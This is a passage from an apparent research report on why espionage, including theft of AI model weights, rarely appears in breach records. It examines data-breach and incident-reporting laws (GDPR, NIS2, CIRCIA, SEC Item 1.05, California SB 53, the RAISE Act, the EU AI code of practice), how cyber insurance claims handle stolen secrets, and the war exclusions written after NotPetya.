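Many of the news stories behind VCDB records exist because a law required the victim to tell its customers. But most breach-reporting laws protect people whose personal details leak, so a company that loses its most valuable design generally doesn't have to report the theft under them if no personal details were exposed. The laws that do cover stolen designs or model weights mostly send the reports to officials who keep them confidential. These gaps limit what ought to be the best remedy for missing cases, a legal duty that takes away the victim's choice about whether to report.

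### Laws that protect personal data

Every US state has a breach notification law. California's, the first, took effect in 2003. It applies when an unauthorised person acquires a resident's name together with a detail such as a Social Security number or medical information, or a username together with its password. A company that has to notify more than 500 Californians must also send a sample of the letter to the state's attorney general, who publishes it. Companies must tell the attorney general about breaches affecting at least 250 residents in Texas, or even one resident in Maine. Both states also publish lists of reported breaches, and researchers draw on archives like these.

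Source code and model weights are not personal information, so copying them triggers none of these laws. But if a spy copied a developer's weights and also took a payroll file on 600 Californian employees, the developer would have to write to the employees, and the state's attorney general would publish the letter. A researcher would find a payroll breach at a software company and would probably have no way to tell that the weights were also stolen.

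Researchers' filters can also remove espionage cases. *Discerning Cyber Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes how ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, used companies' reports under state rules to measure how incidents affected share prices. To exclude inconsequential events, ISS kept only incidents with at least 10,000 "impacted individuals", which left 176. This filter is sensible for studying privacy breaches, but it would exclude a theft of source code, which affects no individuals in this sense.

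The US health regulator's public list has the same bias. Healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patients' records must report a breach affecting 500 or more people within 60 days of discovering it. They report smaller breaches once a year, and the regulator doesn't list those individually. The rules cover an AI developer only for patient records it processes for a hospital or health insurer.

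In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to report a personal data breach to its data protection regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The company has to tell the people affected only if the risk is high, and the GDPR does not require regulators to publish the reports. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring reports to regulators only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Both the current and proposed rules cover only personal data.

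Stolen model weights are harder to classify under the GDPR than stolen source code. Models can memorise parts of their training data, and the European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. A developer might therefore have to treat copied weights as a personal data breach. It could argue that the risk to individuals is low because a thief would struggle to extract anyone's details, which seems right if the thief is a state that wants the model for its abilities.

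### Laws that protect essential services

NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services, covers harm to the service as well as to personal data. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and many were late. A covered company must warn the national authority within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, send a fuller report within 72 hours, and send a final report within a month of the fuller one. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company or considerable damage to others.

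For cloud providers, data centres and some other digital services, a 2024 EU regulation sets more precise tests for when an incident must be reported, including the actual or possible exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. Secret model weights would very likely qualify. This clearly matters for big cloud companies that train their own models, such as Google and Microsoft, but it is less clear whether a developer that only sells access to a model over the internet counts as a cloud provider. National authorities send anonymised totals to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, every three months, so the public can expect aggregates at most.

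The American counterpart is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. The duty to report starts only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a final rule. The proposed rule, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would require a company to report a "substantial cyber incident" within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. The definition includes a substantial loss of confidentiality, and CISA lists the intentional, unauthorised exfiltration of sensitive data as an example that would probably qualify. The theft of model weights or source code would fit that example.

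A large AI developer would probably have to comply, because the proposal applies to organisations in critical sectors, including information technology, that exceed the small-business size limit. It also covers companies of any size in those sectors that knowingly provide software or services to the federal government.

CIRCIA reports would contain much of the information needed to estimate how common espionage is. Companies would have to say, where they know, how long the intruder had access before discovery, what categories of information the intruder took, and who they believe was responsible. CISA also decided that an attack's sophistication should not affect whether it is reportable, so a state's use of a stolen password would count. The rule also defines who has to report, and CISA estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations. This would give analysts a denominator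 that the DBIR and the VCDB lack.

The public wouldn't see the reports, because the proposal exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. The statute does require CISA to publish aggregated, anonymised findings every quarter. A quarterly count of technology companies that lost proprietary data would be more useful for estimating a base rate than anything in the DBIR, but the statute doesn't require findings that specific.

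CISA's proposed incident-reporting rule was not yet binding in late 2026. The agency missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, looked for hints about the final text in the agency's June meetings with industry. In October, the law firm Wiley wrote in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that it remained unclear how much CISA had changed. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Other organisations can report voluntarily and can have their information protected from disclosure.

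Companies that sell to the government have further duties. Defence contractors must already report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense. Starks (2026), in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish*, reported that similar rules for other federal contractors, with a 72-hour reporting deadline, were close to completion. The new rules protect "controlled unclassified information", meaning government material that is sensitive but not classified. A developer's own model weights wouldn't normally count.

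### The securities rule

Since 18 December 2023, companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have had to publicly disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events between regular reports. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) describes an incident as material if a reasonable investor would consider it important enough to change their view of the company. The rule applies to any information on the company's systems, and the SEC's 2022 proposal gave stolen intellectual property as an example, so theft of model weights or source code can qualify.

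The company must file within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, but the rule requires only that it make that decision without unreasonable delay. Debevoise (2024), a law firm that tracks the filings, found that in the rule's first 100 days companies took an average of 5.45 business days from detecting an incident to disclosing it. That average is probably too low, since a company that took four months to decide could not have been in the sample. It is also a poor guide to spying cases, because a company that finds an intruder's tools may need months to learn what left the network, whereas one whose systems have stopped working knows quickly that it has a problem.

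The Attorney General can postpone a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can add another 30, then a further 60 in extraordinary circumstances. Any delay beyond that would need the SEC's approval. A state's theft of model weights is an obvious candidate for such a delay. A four-month delay only moves some cases into the next year, so it distorts a yearly count far less than a company's decision that the theft was immaterial.

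Anthropic came under Item 1.05 when it went public in November 2026. It must now also describe in its annual reports how it manages cyber risk and whether past incidents have materially affected it. While it was private, it had no duty to tell the public if its model weights were stolen. Google and Meta were already listed, and a developer that stays private still has no such duty. From now on, the lack of a filing from Anthropic will provide a little information, but only about thefts that the company noticed and judged material.

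Few companies file under Item 1.05. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025) counted 26 that had done so by 11 February 2025, and many of the early filings said the incident had no material impact. In May 2024 the SEC told companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material, and to use another item, such as Item 8.01, for voluntary disclosures. From April 2024 to early 2025, 15 companies used the mandatory item and 26 used the voluntary one, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025).

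By 21 May 2026 the totals were 29 mandatory and 50 voluntary disclosures, according to ComplianceHub's *SEC Cybersecurity 8-K Disclosure Two-Year Tracker 2026* (2026), which summarises a later Debevoise count. If Debevoise counted the same way both times, only three more companies used the mandatory Item 1.05 in the latest 15 months, compared with 26 in the first 14. Most of the voluntary disclosures never led to a finding of materiality. For example, the rent-to-own company Upbound said its 2026 incidents were not material and promised to reassess, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide. River Financial filed under the mandatory item as recently as June 2026.

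Twenty-nine companies in 29 months is 12 a year. If about 6,000 companies are subject to the rule, that is roughly 0.2% per firm-year, or 0.5% with the voluntary disclosures included. Cyentia's rate for significant incidents, 9%, is 17 to 45 times as high. The definitions differ, since a significant incident needn't be material. But listed companies tend to be large, and large companies have more incidents each, so the true gap may be wider. The filings cover incidents of every kind, so the rate for espionage must be lower still.

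### Duties written for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant for the most advanced models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition explicitly includes stolen model weights, but only if the access or exfiltration "results in death or bodily injury".

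A theft of model weights that injures nobody is therefore not reportable under the law's stolen-weights category. For example, a state could copy a model to help its own engineers catch up without injuring anyone. If it later used the model in an attack that killed people, the developer could report the theft only after learning of the connection. The law also counts harm from a "catastrophic risk", but that test is no easier to meet because such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage.

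The public will see little of what developers do report. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests, though the emergency office must publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. Large developers must also publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights, but these descriptions don't show whether any weights have been stolen.

New York's RAISE Act came close to setting a stricter rule. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours, even if it injured nobody, if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A foreign intelligence service's theft of a model that could help design weapons would arguably have met this test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill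 in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the 72-hour deadline but follows California's definitions closely, so it probably doesn't cover a theft that injures nobody.

The EU goes furthest. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The code of practice the Commission published in July 2025 explains how they can comply and sets a reporting deadline for each type of incident. For a serious cybersecurity breach of the model, including exfiltration of its weights, the first report is due within five days. The code sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage for reporting such a breach.

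The European duty is limited because the code is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Another limit is that the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, so a developer could argue that the code goes beyond the Act. A signatory that did not report a stolen model would still have to explain itself to the AI Office, which has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The reports are confidential, and neither the Act nor the code requires the AI Office to publish how many it receives.

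### A state copies the weights and nothing else

Suppose a foreign state copies the weights of a publicly traded American AI developer's best model. The developer notices a month later. The intruder took no personal data, nothing stopped working and nobody was hurt. The developer sells its models in the EU and to the US government.

| Law | Does the developer have to report? | Who would see the report |
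|---|---|---|
| US state notification laws | No | |
| Federal health-breach rules | No | |
| GDPR | Probably not, unless the weights contain recoverable personal data | Data protection regulator |
| NIS2 | Yes if it counts as a cloud provider; otherwise only if disruption, loss or damage to others is severe enough | National authority |
| CIRCIA | Not yet; probably yes under the 2024 proposal | CISA and other federal agencies |
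| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Yes, if it judges the theft material | Everyone |
| California SB 53 | No | |
| New York RAISE Act | Not in force until 2027; probably not then | |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if it signed the code | AI Office |

Officials in Brussels could learn of the theft within a week of the developer noticing it, but the American public would find out only if the developer decided that the theft was material. If the developer were a private company, no law in the table would make the theft public.

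In an invented example, developers notice 20 such thefts. Sixteen are at companies that have signed the EU code, so the AI Office holds 16 reports. Twelve are at listed companies, which judge a third of them material, so the public sees four filings. An analyst working from public records would have a reported fraction of 0.2, while the fraction known to officials would be 0.8. Cases missing from public records may therefore still be known to officials.

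### Would a serious theft be material anyway?

The argument that AI developers need no special public duty to disclose thefts is persuasive for a listed company that does little except build models. Investors value a company like Anthropic mainly for its models, so it is hard to imagine a reasonable investor ignoring the loss of the best one. The securities rule should therefore already cover any theft serious enough to matter, and a company that hid one would risk fines and shareholder lawsuits. The argument is weaker for Google, where the models are one part of a very large business.

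Even a specialised developer may not have to disclose the theft of its model's weights. It still has the weights and can sell access to the model as before, and its next model may replace the stolen one within months. US courts judge whether an uncertain event is material to investors by weighing its probability and its size. If a developer worth $1 trillion sees a 2% chance that the stolen copy will cost it 5% of its value, the expected loss is $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company, and its lawyers could defend either disclosing the theft or staying silent. The state that stole the model might use it to write malware or speed up weapons research, and most of that harm would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

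Companies have also tended to withhold their more severe attacks, according to Amir, Levi and Livne's *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018). The study compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they withheld but outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack came to light, but by only 0.7% for disclosed ones. Part of the larger fall may have been investors punishing the silence. The study predates the 2023 rule, which should have made silence riskier. It also could not include attacks that nobody ever revealed, and successful spying is especially likely to stay hidden.

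Companies can also disclose a breach without giving the details needed to measure espionage. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies for misleading investors about intrusions linked to the state-sponsored SolarWinds campaign. The companies settled without admitting the findings. One of them, the email security firm Mimecast, had disclosed its intrusion, but the SEC found that it had not said what kind of code the attacker took. A researcher using Mimecast's filings to count source code thefts could have recorded the breach correctly and still misjudged what the company had lost.

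## Why does stolen intellectual property rarely show up in cyber insurance claims?

Stolen intellectual property rarely shows up in cyber insurance claims because insurers pay the cost of dealing with an intrusion and almost never pay what a stolen secret was worth. A victim of spying can often claim only for the investigation, and the insurer has little reason to record what the intruder wanted. Claims therefore do little to fill the gap that reporting laws leave for espionage, even though a company may tell its insurer about a break-in it doesn't disclose to investors, because the insurer will pay some of the bills.

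### What a cyber policy pays for

Cyber policies combine first-party cover, which pays the policyholder's own costs, with liability cover, which pays for claims others make against the policyholder. *Cyber Coverage Part* (2019), a specimen policy from the insurer Hiscox, lists six kinds of loss. The table shows the likely relevance of each to a quiet theft.

| Cover | What the insurer pays for | If a spy copies a design and leaves |
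|---|---|---|
| Breach costs | Investigators, lawyers, letters to people whose details leaked | Investigators and lawyers, under many policies |
| Extortion | Negotiators and ransoms | Nothing, because a spy makes no demand |
| Data recovery | Restoring damaged or deleted files | Nothing, because the files are intact |
| Business interruption | Income lost while systems are down | Nothing, unless the company shuts systems down to remove the intruder |
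| Claims by others | Legal defence, damages and settlements | Nothing, unless the files held other people's data |
| Regulators' proceedings | Legal defence and penalties | Usually nothing without personal data |

A criminal who steals the same design and threatens to publish it can cause a much larger claim, because the insurer may pay the ransom. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has a cyber policy for small and mid-sized companies that defines an "extortion threat" to include a threat to divulge the company's proprietary information, according to the text reproduced by PropertyCasualty360, an insurance publication. Stolen secrets therefore appear in claims data mainly when the thief demands money.

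Whether an insurer pays to investigate spying depends on the policy wording. The 2018 ISO form paid breach expenses only for a "security breach", which it defined as someone acquiring personal information. A company that had only a design stolen would have struggled to claim for its forensic work. PropertyCasualty360's *ISO Commercial Cyber Product Replaced* (2021) describes a successor form that also pays to investigate a "cyber incident", which covers any unauthorised access to the company's systems. Insurers that adopted the new wording would have received more claims for forensic work even if the number of intrusions had stayed the same.

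Policies also differ in how much proof they require. Tokio Marine HCC's *CyberGuard Plus Policy* (2026) pays for a forensics firm, but the policyholder must provide "clear evidence" that its loss resulted directly from the insured event. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund, which insures lawyers, pays for the response to an "actual or reasonably suspected" breach. A company that finds faint traces of an old intruder would probably find it easier to claim under the Oregon wording.

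Most of these policies cover incidents the company discovers during the policy period. Under the ISO form, a company that discovers in 2020 that a former employee broke in during 2016 can claim on its 2020 policy. Hiscox's form also requires the event to have begun after a "retroactive date" stated in the policy. That condition is more likely to rule out a claim for long-running espionage than one for ransomware.

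### Why the secret itself falls outside the policy

Insurance is meant to put policyholders back where they were before the loss. A company whose design a spy has copied still has the design, so there is nothing to restore. Coverage is similarly limited even when an attacker destroys the only copy. Under the 2018 ISO form, insurers pay to restore files but not "the cost to duplicate research that led to the development" of the data. If nobody can restore the files, the insurer pays for blank storage media. Guidance from Beazley, a specialist insurer, similarly excludes "the value of lost data that is not restored". Insurers that won't pay for the value of destroyed research are unlikely to pay for research that someone copied.

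A secret is also hard to price, because the damage depends on who took it and whether they can use it. Suppose a company would lose $200 million in sales if a rival mastered its manufacturing process, and experts put the chance of that between 5% and 50%. The expected loss is then between $10 million and $100 million, and the insurer would have to settle the claim before anyone knew which estimate was closer.

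The harm also arrives too late for most policies. Business interruption cover pays for income lost while systems are down and for a limited period, which the newer ISO form extended from 90 to 180 days. If a rival needs three years to turn a stolen design into a product, the damage comes after that period and without any interruption to the victim's systems.

*An Introduction to Cyber* (American Academy of Actuaries, 2023) compares the policies that insurers file with US state regulators, and the types of cover it describes do not include payment for the value of a copied secret. It also quotes US insurance regulators, who include "theft of customer lists or trade secrets" among the risks that cyber insurance may cover. That probably refers to the cost of responding to such a theft, or to a few unusual policies. One definition of a trade secret in the paper requires the secret to be accounted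 for in the company's financial statements. Companies generally can't record their own research as an asset, so much of an AI developer's most valuable work would not meet that definition.

Older kinds of policy are unlikely to cover the losses that cyber insurance leaves out. Gilford and Rosenthal (2022), in *Insurance for Data Breaches, Cyber Crime, and Unauthorized Privacy Disclosures*, found US courts divided over whether property insurance covers lost or damaged data. In a 2013 case, a federal court in Kentucky held that stolen email addresses were not tangible property. Insurers have also added exclusions for cyber losses to many traditional policies.

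### Between cyber insurance and intellectual property insurance

Companies can also buy intellectual property insurance, but it mostly covers legal disputes over patents and trademarks. *Insuring the Unseen* (Johansmeyer, 2025), a policy paper by a University of Kent researcher who also works in reinsurance, analyzes the gap in espionage coverage between cyber and intellectual property insurance. It divides a spying operation into five phases and examines which insurance could cover each.

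| Phase | What happens | Insurance that could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The spy chooses a goal | None |
| Recognition | The spy looks for a way in | None |
| Infiltration | The spy enters the network and finds the information | Cyber |
| Extraction | The spy leaves, with or without data | Cyber and intellectual property |
| Sale | The spy sells what was stolen | Intellectual property |

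Johansmeyer writes that at the infiltration stage, the fact that the attack was espionage is "effectively incidental", because the company has the same bills for investigators and lawyers after any intrusion. The value of the secret matters only in the last two phases. A state that wants a design for its own industry has no reason to sell it, so the final phase may never happen. The victim may also never notice the operation, in which case it files no claim.

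Trade secret value insurance would cover this kind of loss, since it pays when someone steals or discloses the policyholder's secrets. But an underwriter in the Lloyd's of London market told Johansmeyer that the market for it was "vanishingly small", with only "a handful of policies". Even if every holder reported every theft, so few policies would provide little evidence of how often trade secrets are stolen. For example, if 20 policies were in force for five years (100 policy-years), a true theft rate of 3% a year would still produce no claims about one time in twenty.

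Johansmeyer gives annual prices for intellectual property insurance of 0.5% to 2.5% of the amount insured. These prices can't be treated as insurers' estimates of the yearly chance of a total loss from theft, because the market mostly insures legal disputes and nobody has enough claims from stolen secrets to check them.

Johansmeyer's main example of useful stolen secrets comes from Chimera, a hacking group that broke into at least seven companies in Taiwan's semiconductor industry in 2018 and 2019. A cyber policy would have paid for some of the response to the intrusions but not for the stolen chip designs. Johansmeyer also considers China's theft of files on the F-35 fighter jet between 2009 and 2013, and argues that China couldn't make full use of them. The theft may still have cost more than $100 million, but a standard cyber policy would have covered only the response to the break-in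 and perhaps some later forensic work.

Johansmeyer argues that espionage is insurable and that the industry has mostly overlooked it. Insurers need many separate policyholders, losses they can't predict, and losses that won't ruin them. An attack can be unpredictable to the insurer even if the spy chose the victim deliberately, since the insurer doesn't know which customer will be next. Insurers have also absorbed single losses as large as $1.7 billion, the total for the drug company Merck after the NotPetya malware attack of 2017.

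The claim that the industry overlooked espionage needs some qualification. The 2018 ISO form excludes losses arising from "any actual or alleged patent or trade secret violation" and names the Economic Espionage Act, the US law against stealing trade secrets. Read literally, this could exclude theft from the policyholder, but it is probably meant for policyholders accused of stealing from someone else. Beazley (2021) explicitly limits its exclusion to misappropriation of trade secrets by the policyholder or with its leaders' knowledge. The summary in Beazley's *Cyber insurance policy* (2024) lists only "misappropriation of information", so a company reading it might think the exclusion applies to theft of its own secrets. Many policies also have war exclusions, which may rule out claims for some state attacks.

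Pricing the cover is a harder problem for insurers than surviving the losses. To insure a secret for $100 million, an insurer would need to charge about $1 million a year before expenses if the annual chance of theft were 1%, and about $10 million if it were 10%. To choose between those prices, it would need to know how often such thefts happen, which is what companies hoped to learn from insurers. The companies most eager to buy would also tend to be the most likely targets, and one campaign can hit several companies at once, as Chimera did, which could leave an insurer with claims from several policyholders. Johansmeyer acknowledges that historical data and pricing are a challenge, as they are elsewhere in cyber insurance.

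One of Johansmeyer's proposals, a "parametric" policy, would avoid the valuation problem by paying an agreed sum when defined events occur. Here, the policy might pay when investigators confirm that a capable thief took the secret and that someone used it. Johansmeyer acknowledges that proving those events would be difficult. But if AI developers bought such policies, their insurers would have a record of confirmed thefts and a count of the companies covered.

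### One theft, from discovery to claim

A hypothetical chip designer learns from the FBI that a state hacking group has been in its network for a year. It notifies its insurer and hires investigators and lawyers. The investigators conclude that the intruder copied the files for an unreleased chip. The company takes its network offline for a weekend to remove the intruder, then rebuilds the network. Four years later, a foreign rival launches a similar chip.

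| Cost to the company | Amount | Does the insurer cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators and lawyers | $400,000 | Yes |
| Income lost over the weekend | $50,000 | Yes, after a waiting period |
| Rebuilding and improving the network | $2 million | Mostly not |
| Sales lost to the rival | $150 million | No |

The policy covers $450,000, about 0.3% of the total. The insurer's file would record unauthorised access, a forensic bill and a short interruption. The adjuster doesn't need to decide whether the intruder was a spy, because the payment would be the same for a thief who wanted customers' card numbers. The forensic report may name the state group, but someone would have to read it and enter that detail in a database.

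A theft could also go unclaimed because of the retention, the amount a company pays itself before the insurer pays anything. On a covered loss of $450,000, the insurer pays $350,000 if the retention is $100,000. If the retention is $1 million, the insurer pays nothing, and the company might not report the theft. The American Academy of Actuaries gives $1 million as the top of the common range, and larger companies tend to choose higher retentions.

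A theft can also lead to a claim by a company other than the one that owned the secret, because liability cover can extend to the loss or disclosure of other companies' data. If the spy had taken the designs from the chip designer's supplier, the designer could have sued the supplier, and the supplier's insurer might have paid. An analyst counting claims would then record an intrusion at the supplier and nothing for the designer.

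### What the largest public claims study can show

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* is the largest public study of cyber claims. Verizon's DBIR team worked on it with CyberAcuView, an organisation that major insurers founded to pool their claims data. The dataset contains 69,683 US claims, 38,181 of them with recorded losses, for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025.

Verizon estimated the cost of each incident by adding the policyholder's deductible to the insurer's loss. The chip designer's claim, with a $100,000 retention and a $350,000 payment, would count as $450,000. For claims still open, Verizon used the amount the insurer had set aside. The median loss was $83,000, and one claim in ten exceeded $920,000. Verizon left 2025 out of its comparisons between years because 60% of that year's claims were still open.

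Verizon describes these losses as a minimum. They leave out uninsured costs, such as the chip designer's lost sales, and some are capped. About 0.7% of claims reached the policy limit, and many policies have lower limits for particular kinds of cost. Large companies also buy layers of coverage from several insurers, and the dataset may contain only one layer. These caps probably matter less for espionage than for ransomware, because the covered part of a spying case is usually small.

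Verizon's treatment of small claims matters more. It dropped "zero-dollar claims", where the insurer paid nothing and set nothing aside, because it knew only that the loss was below the deductible. The 31,502 claims without a recorded loss are 45% of the dataset. A quiet theft that led only to a forensic bill is likely to be among them. The $1,000 minimum in NetDiligence's financial analysis has a similar effect.

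The study has no espionage category. Verizon groups claims into ransomware, business email compromise (in which a fraudster tricks a company into paying a false invoice), and supply-chain and third-party incidents. The last group is the most likely to include spying because it covers malware hidden in software that other companies use, a method state hackers used in the SolarWinds campaign. But it makes up only 2% of claims, and some of those are for outages caused by faulty software, with no attacker involved.

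A few ransomware claims could also conceal thefts. In 48% of ransomware claims, the company did not claim for a ransom or for restoring data. Verizon suggests that some of the attackers failed to encrypt anything important or only boasted of a break-in. A spy who planted ransomware to disguise a theft could leave the same pattern, though the study gives no evidence that this is common.

Most espionage claims would probably fall outside the named groups. Ransomware accounts for 45% of manufacturing claims and email fraud for 18%, which leaves 37%, or about 1,840 of 4,965 claims. If espionage's 15% share of manufacturing breaches in the 2026 DBIR also held for claims, there would be about 745 espionage claims, which would fit in the remainder. But the remainder must also include lost laptops, misdirected emails and ordinary hacking, so it could contain no espionage claims at all. In the other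 four industries that Verizon breaks down, the remainder ranges from 29% in public administration to 43% in education.

CyberAcuView's members could narrow that range by counting the claims where the only cost was an investigation, then removing those involving personal data. This would give a rough upper limit on how many paid claims involved espionage, though it would miss any spying that also interrupted the business.

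Even a good count of espionage claims would not give a yearly rate, because the study measures what claims cost and does not include the number of policies the insurers had sold. Chubb does divide claims by policies, but it would still have to identify the espionage cases first.

The study is also a poor match for AI developers. Verizon publishes separate results for education, healthcare, manufacturing, public administration and retail, which together account for about a third of the claims. It publishes none for the information industry, which includes software publishers. A developer could look up the results for companies with similar revenue, but those combine software companies with hospitals and shops.

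### Who buys cyber insurance

Only companies with cyber insurance can file claims. Gilford and Rosenthal cite a survey in which the share of companies with cover rose from 47% in 2019 to 61% in 2022. If the rate of intrusions and the kinds of buyer stayed the same, that increase would produce about 30% more claims.

The companies that buy cyber insurance also differ from the likely targets of spying. Industry surveys from 2017 and 2018, which the American Academy of Actuaries summarises, found that healthcare organisations were the largest group of buyers and were increasingly buying cover to protect patients' information. Small and medium-sized businesses made up most of the market. The surveys are old, but healthcare still has more claims in Verizon's study than any other industry with its own table.

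Very large technology firms may insure much of the risk themselves, either by keeping enough cash to pay for an incident or by setting up a "captive", an insurance company that the firm owns and that insures only its owner. Johansmeyer reports that companies' use of captives for cyber risk began to increase significantly in 2022, after a wave of ransomware raised the price of ordinary cover. There seems to be no public count of the technology firms that use captives.

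The largest companies plausibly self-insure, because even a large cyber policy is small relative to their value. The bank Capital One reportedly had $400 million of cyber insurance when it was breached in 2019, one of the larger amounts on record. That is 0.04% of the value of a $1 trillion company, so a company that size has less reason than a mid-sized one to pay an insurer to take on the risk.

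A captive's claims would probably not reach CyberAcuView, which collects data from commercial insurers. Some could appear if the captive's owner also bought "excess" cover, which pays only after a loss exceeds a lower layer of insurance. Excess policies account for 20% of the manufacturing claims in Verizon's study but only 1.5% of those from small businesses. The losses from a ransomware attack that stops a factory can easily exceed the lower layer, but the bill for a forensic investigation rarely will. An AI developer that bore the first $10 million of every loss could investigate several intrusions a year without any of them appearing in a commercial insurer's records.

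## Did the war exclusions written after NotPetya remove state attacks from insurers' records?

The war exclusions written after NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, have probably removed few cases of spying from insurers' records, because most of them apply only to war and to attacks that badly damage a whole country. The broadest clause excludes any theft by a state, but there seems to be no public count of the policies that contain it. Insurers refused very large claims after NotPetya, but these were made on property policies with much older wording, so the losses would not have appeared in cyber claims data.

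### NotPetya and the lawsuits that followed

On 27 June 2017, NotPetya spread through companies that did business in Ukraine. The attackers had broken into the maker of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and hidden the malware in the program's updates. NotPetya encrypted files and displayed a ransom demand, but most victims could not recover their data. It reached at least 64 countries, including Russia. In 2018, the United States and Britain blamed Russia for the attack. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* put the economic damage at $10 billion and the insured loss at more than $3 billion.

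NotPetya infected about 10,000 computers at the drug company Merck within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all. Merck had 26 "all risks" property policies, with $1.75 billion of cover above a $150 million deductible, according to the New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Most of the insurers that were still in the case at the appeal had refused to pay in August 2018, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia very likely carried out the attack.

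The insurers argued that "hostile" covered anything a government did out of ill will. A trial court rejected this in December 2021, noting that insurers knew about state cyberattacks and had not changed their wording. The appeal court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion required military action, and that an attack through commercial accounting software did not qualify, whoever launched it. The courts therefore never decided whether Russia was responsible, which Merck and the insurers disputed. Eight insurers were still disputing $699 million of cover. Merck settled on the eve of a hearing at the state's supreme court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reported that the terms are confidential.

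The snack maker Mondelez had a similar dispute with the insurer Zurich. NotPetya damaged 1,700 of Mondelez's servers and 24,000 laptops, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and the company claimed more than $100 million. Its property policy expressly covered damage from malicious code, according to Masters (2022), a lawyer's presentation on war exclusions. Zurich agreed to advance $10 million, refused the claim on 1 June 2018, then withdrew the refusal in July. Mondelez sued that year, and they settled in 2022, shortly before the trial was due to end, so no court ruled on the exclusion.

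Craig Dunn of the insurance broker Aon told The Record that the Mondelez policy "was not a cyberinsurance policy" but a property policy with some cover for cyber events. Most of the insured NotPetya losses fell on policies like this. Artemis, an insurance news site, published an early estimate that just over $300 million of a $2.7 billion insured loss fell on policies written to cover cyberattacks. *NotPetya insured loss could creep 30%+ as tail develops* (Gallin, 2019) gives a later estimate that about 85% of more than $3 billion fell on property policies that neither mentioned nor excluded cyberattacks. Cyber claims data could therefore have captured about a tenth to a seventh of the insured loss. Verizon's large claims study captured none of it, because it starts with incidents in January 2019.

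An attack like NotPetya would probably produce more cyber insurance claims today, because property insurers have been excluding cyber losses. Hinshaw's *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure* (2020) reports that a UK regulator told insurers to either cover cyber losses explicitly or exclude them by January 2020. One of the resulting property exclusions rules out all losses from malicious cyber acts, so a company whose policy has that wording can only claim for them on a cyber policy. This shift could at least partly offset any drop in recorded cyber claims caused by war exclusions.

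### What the new clauses exclude

Lloyd's is a London insurance market where groups called syndicates sell policies. On 16 August 2022 it told syndicates that from 31 March 2023 standalone cyber policies would need an exclusion for state-backed attacks, according to Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023). The exclusion had to cover losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. It also had to specify whether it applied to computers outside the affected country and how the parties would agree on which state was responsible.

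The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the market's insurers, published four model clauses in November 2021 and revised them in January 2023. The revised clauses that define a "cyber operation" all do so in nearly the same words, as the use of a computer by a state, or at its direction or under its control, to disrupt a computer system or to "copy, remove, manipulate, deny access to or destroy information". The word "copy" brings espionage into the definition, but only espionage by or for a state, so an employee who takes designs to a commercial rival is not carrying out a cyber operation.

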